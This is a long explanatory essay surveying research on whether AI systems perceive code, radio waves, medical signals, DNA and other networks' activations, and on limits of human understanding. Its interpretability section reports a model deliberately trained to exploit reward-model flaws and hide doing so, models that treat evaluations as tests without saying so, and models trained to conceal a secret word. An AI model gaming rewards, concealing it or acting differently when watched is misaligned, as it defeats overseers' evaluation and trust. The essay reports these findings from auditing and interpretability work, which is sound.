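Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *EquiBench*, illustrating it with two Fibonacci programs, one recursive and one iterative. They asked 17 language models whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs did the same thing. Half the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%.

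| Main difference between the programs | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables (Python) | 91.5% | 76.4% |
| Method, such as recursion or a loop (Python) | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| Both names and method (Python) | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Rewritten processor instructions | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Lines removed that may have had no effect (C) | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Reorganised calculations on a graphics processor (CUDA) | 62.3% | 52.4% |

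The models did fairly well when only the names differed, but much worse on CUDA, a language for graphics processors, where two programs can organise the same calculation in very different ways. o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs, but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. Li and colleagues think that models tend to mistake a large difference in structure for a difference in behaviour. Similarly, someone without colour constancy might think a blue cup had changed colour between noon and sunset.

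Li and colleagues also took a pair of CUDA programs that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted a line that makes parallel processes wait for each other. The model still called the programs equivalent. After a hint that such a line was missing, it correctly explained what would go wrong. It could reason about the fault but had not noticed it, and Yudkowsky wanted a codic modality for that kind of noticing.

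These models are now old, and the test was demanding. The programs in the two hardest categories averaged more than 400 lines, and the researchers asked for only a yes or no answer.

More recent models handle small changes easily, at least when they reason. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or rewriting one kind of loop as another. In half the pairs of original and changed programs, one of the changes altered what the program did, for instance by swapping plus and minus. The researchers tested Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

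| Task for Qwen3-235B | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the programs are equivalent | 99.6% | 88.0% |
| The same, after five changes | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| Identify the change that altered the program's behaviour | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| The same, after five changes | 91.3% | 18.2% |

The difference matters because perception shouldn't need step-by-step reasoning, just as you don't have to deduce that a tilted pawn is the same pawn. Without reasoning, Qwen3 could usually tell whether two programs behaved differently, but often couldn't find the cause. In this respect it was more like a person working through code than a person looking at a chessboard. Even with reasoning, none of the five models tested listed all five changes in more than 1.11% of cases, although a codic modality wouldn't necessarily reveal how someone had turned one program into another.

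Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models to prove that pairs of programs were equivalent. The 200 pairs were written in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols, and an automatic checker examined each step of the proofs. Proofs are much harder to fake than answers to a yes-or-no test, on which a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes, because all the pairs were equivalent.

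The checker accepted between 36% and 94% of proofs, depending on the model. When the models could revise their proofs using its feedback, the two best, GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5, exceeded 97%. However, the rules allowed models to leave some steps as assumptions for an automatic solver to check. On problems that both GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol proved, these assumptions covered about 77% of the program statements for GPT-6-Luna and 7% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

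Wang and colleagues also show that a model can reach the right verdict by a faulty argument. In one pair, both programs drew a row of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The original program reset two variables after finishing each pixel, while the optimised version reset them just before starting the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but it claimed that the variables matched every time the main loop began again. One of them could actually be 0 in the first program and 5 in the second. The model handled this case correctly when it had to write a proof for the checker.

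Complete formal proofs are still much harder for models. *OEIS-Equiv* contains 200 pairs of programs that generate the same sequence of numbers, and models must prove each pair equivalent in Lean. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written one of the programs in every pair, but it proved none of the equivalences, and no other model proved more than three. This is weak evidence against a code sense, because seeing that two programs match is different from proving it formally. Many human programmers would recognise that the two Fibonacci programs are equivalent but be unable to prove it in Lean.

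A model's skill at recognising equivalent programs may also depend on the language it practises on. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge whether Haskell programs were equivalent. Its scores improved little or not at all on EquiBench's graphics-processor, processor-instruction and line-removal categories. Yudkowsky expected a sense to be selective, but one that worked for only a few programming languages would be very narrow.

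### Features for code inside language models

Test scores can't settle whether a model perceives code or only reasons about it, so some researchers have examined what happens inside models. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) provides the best evidence for a code sense that nobody designed, though in a very simple world. Jin and Rinard trained a small language model on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with five starting grids and the five grids that resulted, but the model never saw the grids in between. By the end of training, it wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks.

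The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks, to infer the robot's situation from the language model's internal activity. The best probe was 82.3% accurate about the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. In the second half of the language model's training, the probes became more accurate as the model wrote correct programs more often.

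A probe might have computed the robot's situation itself from a record of the commands. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained other probes to predict where the robot would have been if the commands had meant something different. These probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model represented what the commands really do.

A model trained only to predict the next token tracked what each command did to its sample grids, which is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of running each line on sample inputs. But the programs had no loops or conditions, which are much of what makes real code hard to follow. The evidence that the model looked ahead is also weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's situation one step ahead with 79.2% accuracy, less than the 83.9% achieved by assuming that its known situation would stay the same.

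Larger models have internal features for ordinary code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) analysed Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of millions. Some features track type signatures, which specify the kinds of data that a function takes and returns. Others respond to security vulnerabilities, in code and in abstract discussion.

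Anthropic also reports features for bugs in code. According to a summary of the research, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, one responds to mistakes in different programming languages but not to typos in ordinary text. It resembles Yudkowsky's null-pointer example because it picks out a property that very different pieces of code can share. A feature that also responds to a discussion of security is closer to what he would call a concept.

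It is less clear how much such features contribute to good programming. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in a small model, Gemma 2, that predicted whether its solutions to Python problems would work. One feature flagged 98.5% of the failures, but about 30% of the solutions it flagged worked. Given one success and one failure, it would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers measured the feature before the model had written any of its solution, so it can't have been detecting bugs in finished code.

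Tahimic and Cheng also removed a feature associated with correct solutions. This broke 83.6% of the solutions that had previously worked, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. The difference may be evidence that the model has a sense of correctness, but the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing, so it may have lost the ability to write code rather than the ability to tell good code from bad.

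### Did the prediction fail?

Yudkowsky predicted that a mind with a codic modality, or sense for code, might program better than people even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive. The success of models without a designed modality can't refute this, because his prediction was about minds designed to have one. It does show that strong machine programming didn't require designing such a sense.

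The prediction may have failed in a broader sense, because general learning made the idea unnecessary, much as general models have overtaken many systems built for one task. The best AI programmers can also write essays and solve mathematical problems, so they don't show what a mind with primitive general intelligence could do. They were trained on far more code than a person could read in a lifetime, which might explain much of their skill. Like people, they also benefit from step-by-step reasoning and automatic checkers. Language models use many of the same neurons for code as for arithmetic and logic, somewhat as human programmers use general-purpose brain regions.

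However, a code sense may have developed without anyone designing it. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build such a sense, but his criteria concern what it perceives rather than who builds it. A language model can take in a whole program at once if the program fits in its context window. It extracts features over many layers, including some for bugs and, in the robot experiment, some for the effects of commands. Unlike a compiler, it can also use those features to reason about what a program is for.

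The evidence best supports a partial version of this second view. Language models have some of the feature detectors that a codic modality would need, but they recognise that two programs are the same much less reliably than people recognise objects by sight. Models do this well when the programs differ only in variable names, but often fail when the code is organised differently, unless they reason through it.

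A better test could be ablation, in which researchers would find the features that lead a strong model to treat differently written programs as the same, then remove them. If the model became much worse at programming but could still do arithmetic and logic, it would have something like a separate sense for code. If all three abilities declined equally, its programming would probably depend on general reasoning.

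## What do AI systems read in signals that people cannot?

People can read program code, but machines also process data in which people find little or nothing. Some of it comes from signals that human senses can't detect, such as radio waves. Some comes from medical images and recordings that doctors study every day, in which a neural network can find patterns the doctors don't notice. Other data, such as DNA sequences or the activity inside another neural network, has no natural appearance or sound.

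A correct prediction doesn't by itself show what a network has detected. A network that seems to recognise a disease in an X-ray may be recognising the hospital's scanner instead.

### Bodies in radio waves

Radio waves pass through interior walls and bounce off people. In 2018 Mingmin Zhao and colleagues at MIT built RF-Pose, which uses these reflections to estimate the positions of a person's head and joints, such as the shoulders and elbows. According to *When Healthcare Meets Off-the-Shelf WiFi* (2020), RF-Pose's transmitter sweeps through frequencies from 5.46 to 7.24 gigahertz, and each of its antenna arrays has 4 transmitting and 16 receiving antennas.

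The sweep lets the device measure distance. By the time a reflection returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the length of the delay. The smallest difference in distance that such a device can resolve is

c / 2B,

where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the sweep. For RF-Pose this is about 8 centimetres, enough to separate an outstretched arm from a chest. A standard Wi-Fi channel is only 20 megahertz wide, which gives 7.5 metres, more than the length of most rooms.

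Nobody can label radio reflections by eye, so Zhao and colleagues recorded video at the same time. A vision program marked people's joints in the video, and the radio network learned to produce the same marks from the reflections alone. When the people were in plain view, the network scored 62.4 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 68.8 for a camera-based program. It scored 58.1 through a wall, where the camera was useless, although none of its training examples included a wall.

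Ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can't make such a sweep, but it can measure how the strength and phase of a signal change at many nearby frequencies. At a frequency f, the received signal is a sum over all the paths by which the waves arrive:

H(f) = Σ aₖ·e^(−2πi·f·τₖ).

Here aₖ is the strength of the signal along path k and τₖ is its delay. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so moving your hand 1.5 centimetres can lengthen a path by half a wavelength and turn a peak into a trough. This makes the measurements very sensitive to movement, but each one mixes reflections from the person with those from the walls and furniture.

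In *DensePose From WiFi*, Geng, Huang and De la Torre (2023) trained a network to map these measurements onto 24 regions of the body's surface, for several people at once. They describe its performance as comparable to that of image-based methods. This is fair on a lenient measure of whether it located each person, where it scored 87.2 and an image-based network scored 94.4, but on a stricter measure the scores were 43.5 and 84.7.

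In a room layout not in the training data, the lenient score fell from 87.2 to 51.8. The network had evidently learned a good deal about how particular rooms reflect radio waves. A radio sense has to correct for the furniture to work out a body's position, much as colour vision corrects for the lighting. *AdaPose* (2023), which tries to make Wi-Fi systems work in new places, states that these systems are still considerably less accurate than cameras.

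### Radar and light from space

Radio systems that learn from video can identify only what a vision program could have marked, such as joints and patches of skin. Satellite systems are less limited, because different satellites observe the same places in different ways. Radar works at night and through cloud, and responds to the roughness and moisture of the ground. Optical satellites measure bands of visible and infrared light, and the infrared bands show the condition of plants.

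*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that combines many such sources. For each ten-metre square of land, it summarises a year of observations as 64 numbers, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. During training, the model had to reconstruct the original measurements from these numbers, so they had to capture whatever the sources had in common.

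The summaries are useful because good labels are scarce. A government may have checked the crops in only a few hundred fields, far too few to train a large network. A simple classifier that starts from the 64 numbers can learn from those fields and then map the rest of the country. Brown and colleagues tested this approach on varied mapping tasks, without retraining the model for any of them. Their method was the only one that consistently beat the alternatives, and its errors were about 24% lower on average.

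The tests compared the model with other ways of preparing satellite data, not with human analysts, so they don't measure an advantage over people. An analyst can also look at radar and infrared pictures, one after another, and some of the model's information comes from visible light. The model is still a good example of a native channel, because its features come from the satellite data itself and can serve purposes its designers never considered.

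### Eyes, hearts and sleep

Doctors photograph the retina to look for signs of diabetes and eye disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and systolic blood pressure to within 11.23 millimetres of mercury. The blood pressure estimates are too imprecise to replace a cuff.

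Surprisingly, the network could also identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists did not know how to do. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.97. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's retina a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would get 1.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using 84,743 photographs and software that needs no programming. Their network was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In the hospital photographs, it was right for 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and 85.4% of healthy eyes, so the fovea probably provides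 some of the information the network uses.

Researchers have also tried to locate the signal with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reports that the maps from Poplin and colleagues highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and that those from Korot and colleagues also highlighted the fovea. Such maps show which regions affect the output, but not which features within those regions the network uses.

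Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, allow a more direct comparison with experts. Cardiologists normally need an ultrasound scan to find structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve. *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (Poterucha, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoNext, a network trained on more than a million electrocardiograms from patients who had also had a scan. EchoNext correctly classified new patients as having or not having structural disease 77% of the time, compared with 64% for thirteen cardiologists who judged electrocardiograms without its help. The cardiologists did better than chance, so in this case the network extracted more information from a signal that experts could already partly read.

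Sleep recordings combine brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and muscle activity. Specialists use them to identify sleep stages and disorders such as apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on about 585,000 hours of recordings from some 65,000 people. It predicted 130 diseases reasonably well from a single night's recording. In about 85% of pairs of people, it correctly predicted which person would develop dementia sooner.

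Much of SleepFM's accuracy could come from detecting age, since older people sleep differently and are more likely to develop dementia. Thapa and colleagues therefore compared SleepFM with a model that used only each person's age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity, and SleepFM did better. They didn't compare it with specialists, who don't use sleep recordings to forecast most of the diseases.

### Shortcuts

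A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the signal researchers want a system to use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found an example when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Networks could correctly identify more than 99.9% of X-rays by hospital system. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. A network trained on images from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from a third.

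In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They then made one of the most thorough searches for shortcuts the networks might be using. Radiologists know of no reliable way to identify race from these images, though the researchers did not formally test them against the networks. The result is harder to explain because race is a social category rather than a biological one.

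Their preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes networks trained on chest X-rays of more than 240,000 patients in three collections. It includes these tests:

| Possible shortcut | Test | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or equipment | Train on one collection and test on another | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body size | Use only body mass index, without the image | 0.55 |
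| Disease | Use only the diagnoses, without the image | 0.57–0.61 |
| Disease | Test only X-rays with no sign of disease | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |

The researchers also tried to locate the information within the image. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and found that blanking out any one of them made almost no difference. Networks trained on a single square had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.88 for eight of the nine squares. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not recognise the pictures as X-rays, but networks could still identify race from them.

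These tests rule out each simple explanation on its own, but several weak clues together could still account for part of the result. Testing at another hospital can't detect a shortcut that works at every hospital. If technicians across the United States tended to X-ray Black and white patients slightly differently, a network that relied on the difference would still pass that test. Lotter (2024) later found that the way an X-ray is taken and processed influences networks' predictions of race. The preprint's CT results also hint at this, since the AUC fell from 0.96 on scans from the original collection to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere.

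Heart ultrasound gives a clearer example of a shortcut. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including at another institution. Predictions of race were weaker, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71, and did not generalise well. When the researchers changed how age and sex were distributed among the racial groups in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53, which is close to chance, to 0.85. The networks seemed to be estimating traits such as age from the videos and using them to guess race.

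Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar. One network appeared to predict testosterone levels but was only predicting sex. Age and sex explained some, but not all, of the networks' accuracy in predicting blood pressure and body fat, so the retina probably carries some separate information about blood pressure and body fat.

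A network that takes a shortcut, such as relying on the settings of an X-ray machine, has still detected a real pattern that radiologists miss. But the pattern reflects the machine rather than the patient, and it may vanish when the hospital buys a new machine.

Hidden information can also do harm. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network that had learned only to detect disease in chest X-rays, then trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal activity. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. If such a network used this information to make worse diagnoses for Black patients, a radiologist could not notice by looking at the same X-rays.

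### Reading DNA

A DNA sequence is a long string of four letters, A, C, G and T, and even a geneticist can learn very little by looking at it. Biologists have needed experiments and software to find out what a stretch of it does.

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA, as a language model predicts the next token of text. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes across all forms of life. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, the model has up to 40 billion parameters and can process up to a million letters at a time.

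Researchers can use it to judge a mutation without any further training. They calculate how probable the model finds the sequence with and without the change:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence).

A very negative score means the mutation makes the sequence look unlike the DNA of living things. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so mutations with such scores often damage a gene. The Arc Institute, which led the project, reports that Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at separating harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer.

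Evo 2 also seems to have developed feature detectors. Researchers analysed its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, the method used to find Claude's features for bugs. Some of Evo 2's features respond to the borders of protein-coding stretches, and others to viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Nobody had labelled either for the model. The borders are a little like edges in a picture, since a system has to find them before it can work out what a gene does.

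Evo 2 can also write new DNA, but this ability is harder to evaluate. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a 2025 commentary, argues that many tests of it may measure recall, because the model could be reproducing sequences similar to those in its training data. The commentary also notes that nobody had tested the generated genomes in living cells. Later that year, researchers used genomes written by Evo models to build viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. But they had first trained the models further on close relatives of the target virus, so recall could still have helped.

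AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, was trained on laboratory measurements as well as DNA sequences. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along them, such as how active each gene is and how tightly the DNA is packed. To assess a mutation, researchers compare the model's predictions for the sequence with and without it. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best other models on 25 of 26 tests of this kind.

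An independent laboratory test of AlphaGenome's predictions was less encouraging. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured whether 166 genetic variants changed the activity of the DNA around them. AlphaGenome predicted a significant change in at least one measurement for 18 of the 29 variants that had an effect in the laboratory, and for 64 of the 137 that had none. Its predictions of gene activity alone distinguished the two groups barely better than chance (AUC 0.52).

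The comparison may be a slightly unfair test of AlphaGenome. The laboratory method tests a short piece of DNA outside its normal place in the chromosome, whereas the model predicts what happens in that normal place, so the two could disagree without either being wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that success on the developers' tests may not carry over to every experiment biologists want to interpret.

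### Reading the activity of other networks

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. These numbers contain a lot of information about what the model is doing, but people can't interpret them just by looking. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words.

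*Activation Oracles* (2025) develops one approach, which is to train a model to answer questions about a network's activations. The researchers know the right answers because they know which text produced each activation. But this training only works for questions whose answers people can check, and the most interesting facts about a network's activity are usually the ones nobody knows.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two altered copies of the model under study:

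1. The researchers run text through the original model and record an activation from one of its layers.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a token and writes a description in English.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

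To reproduce the numbers accurately, the description has to contain much of the information in them. The researchers measure success as

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation),

where both errors are squared and averaged. A score of 0 means that the descriptions are useless and 1 means that the reconstruction is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

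This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this less likely by first training both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text. To check for a code, they later reworded the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

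The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. The change worked about half the time, with the second line typically ending in "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore identified, though imperfectly, a plan that affected the model's later output.

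The method can reveal things that a model doesn't write down. Developers test how models behave in staged situations, and the results can mislead if a model recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from 50 points in each transcript for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. They found such signs in 4% of a sample of real coding sessions. The figure was above 5% for 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the figure.

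The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was planning.

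*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism in its title. A description can identify the right activation without explaining how the model uses it, just as a street address identifies a house without describing what happens inside.

Descriptions of a model's own activity sometimes provide information that the model can't otherwise use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions about the writers of various texts, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. Across almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the texts themselves. The activity is calculated from the text, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the writer than the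 text does, and only makes that information easier to use.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used one of these tools on models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases. But the tools also have limits. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes question-answering models that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change such a model's score by about ten percentage points.

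Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, an approach that has proved practical. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that helps with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

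### From a narrow predictor to an integrated channel

Most of the systems described so far are narrow predictors. EchoNext estimates the chance of heart disease from an electrocardiogram, but it can't assess whether the patient's new medicine might explain an odd reading. An integrated channel feeds into a general system, which can combine the channel's output with its other information, generate new questions and select what to examine next. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when he refused to call a compiler a sense for code.

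BioReason, a system from 2025, is an early attempt to build such a channel for DNA. Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues fed the internal vectors of a DNA model such as Evo 2 into a language model alongside ordinary text, then trained the combined system to reason in words about how a mutation leads to disease. It scored about 97% on one set of such problems, compared with 88% for a simpler approach. Because the language model receives the DNA model's features directly instead of a one-word answer, it can use details that such an answer would leave out. But BioReason was trained and tested on a fairly narrow range of questions.

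In a 2026 experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further by giving a channel to a system that conducted its own investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use to score a model's answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

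An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why a model behaved strangely. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe and noticed that it unexpectedly included chocolate. The agent then requested descriptions of the model's activity during the writing of the recipe. These mentioned known biases of reward models, which led the agent to conclude that the odd habits had a common cause. Agents with access to such descriptions could succeed without the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

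The agent receives descriptions of fewer than 500 tokens, not the activations themselves. In the terms used for human senses, it has a very good instrument rather than a native channel. An activation oracle comes closer to a native channel because it takes in the activations as vectors alongside its text. However, it only answers questions and doesn't investigate on its own.

The descriptions of the model's activity also didn't help when the answer was available in plain text. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of the model's training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the descriptions were almost a distraction in those runs.

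## Are these capacities out of human reach, or only slow and costly for people?

An investigator who can't read a network's activations can still read an English description of them. Similarly, people can't directly read many of the signals that machines process, but they can learn some of what those signals contain. How much is out of human reach depends on what people lack.

### Four things a person can lack

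Sometimes people lack only the data. Nobody can see infrared light unaided, but a firefighter with an infrared camera can find a person in smoke.

A person may also have the data but be unable to take in enough of it at once, for example when a screen shows a hundred bands of light one after another. People get around this by taking notes, working in teams and using computers to condense the data, but all of these take time.

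In other cases people can see the information they need but have never learned what to look for. Ophthalmologists examined retinal photographs for decades without learning to tell men's from women's. Teaching might solve this if someone can work out what to teach.

Finally, a person may lack the experience of having a sense. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that someone could learn how a bat's sonar works and still not know what perceiving with it is like. In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Philosophers dispute whether she learns a new fact or gains something else, such as the ability to imagine red.

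Either way, Mary could already predict which wavelengths people would call red. So a person can lack an experience and still know a great deal about what the sense detects. The other three gaps matter more for what people can find out and do.

### The case that nothing is out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that follows simple rules and has unlimited memory. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time could do the same by following the program one step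 at a time.

The EMO language model uses about a billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person doing this arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second, would need more than 60 years to work out a single token, and might still not know why the model produced it.

Deutsch therefore needs the further premise that people can understand whatever there is to understand, as well as compute it. He argues that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that this method works on any subject. If a machine understood something we couldn't, he thinks, the only obstacle could be our speed or memory, and we can add to both with computers. He compares belief in a deeper obstacle to belief in the supernatural.

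The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks that intelligence has an upper limit, according to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion (2026). Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Machines have other advantages, such as perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

Yann LeCun has called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. He thinks people play chess badly, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis described brains and large AI models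 as approximate Turing machines that can learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all.

Hassabis's argument depends on the words "enough time, memory and data". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

### What a finite mind can learn

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. But they argue that even if brains are, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny share of possible problems. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

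A simple count supports them. Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of n yes-or-no facts. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to learn it is to memorise the answers, of which there are

2ⁿ.

With 40 facts, there are about 1.1 trillion answers. Memorising them at 10 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, would take about 3,500 years.

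An ordinary computer can store all those answers, but doubling its memory only makes room for a rule with one more fact. The count therefore shows that no finite mind, human or machine, is general. It also gives every possible rule equal weight, although most rules we meet in the world have patterns. In a conversation with James Manyika, Hassabis observes that most things in nature have a stable structure that has evolved and survived over time (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). A finite mind can hope to learn things with such a structure.

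The practical question is whether some useful patterns are too large for people to grasp but small enough for machines. Smith thinks there may be many such patterns, which he calls "cloud laws". His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind it without much success, and then language models learned to use it fluently. If a pattern can't be divided into pieces that one person can grasp and explain to another, a larger team won't help. For Deutsch's view to hold, such patterns would need a shorter explanation that people could eventually find.

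Chess is a clearer example than language because linguists can state many rules of grammar. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. In one position, forcing checkmate takes 549 moves. A player can look up every move, but nobody has found principles that explain most of them. There may be a short explanation that people haven't discovered, or there may be none.

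Other patterns may be out of reach for both people and machines. Smith quotes a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much depends on chance. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may still be far from them.

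### Could a mind be better in kind?

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly surpass ours. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but also vastly smarter. People could in principle do what the first two do, only more slowly, but extra time might not be enough for them to match the third.

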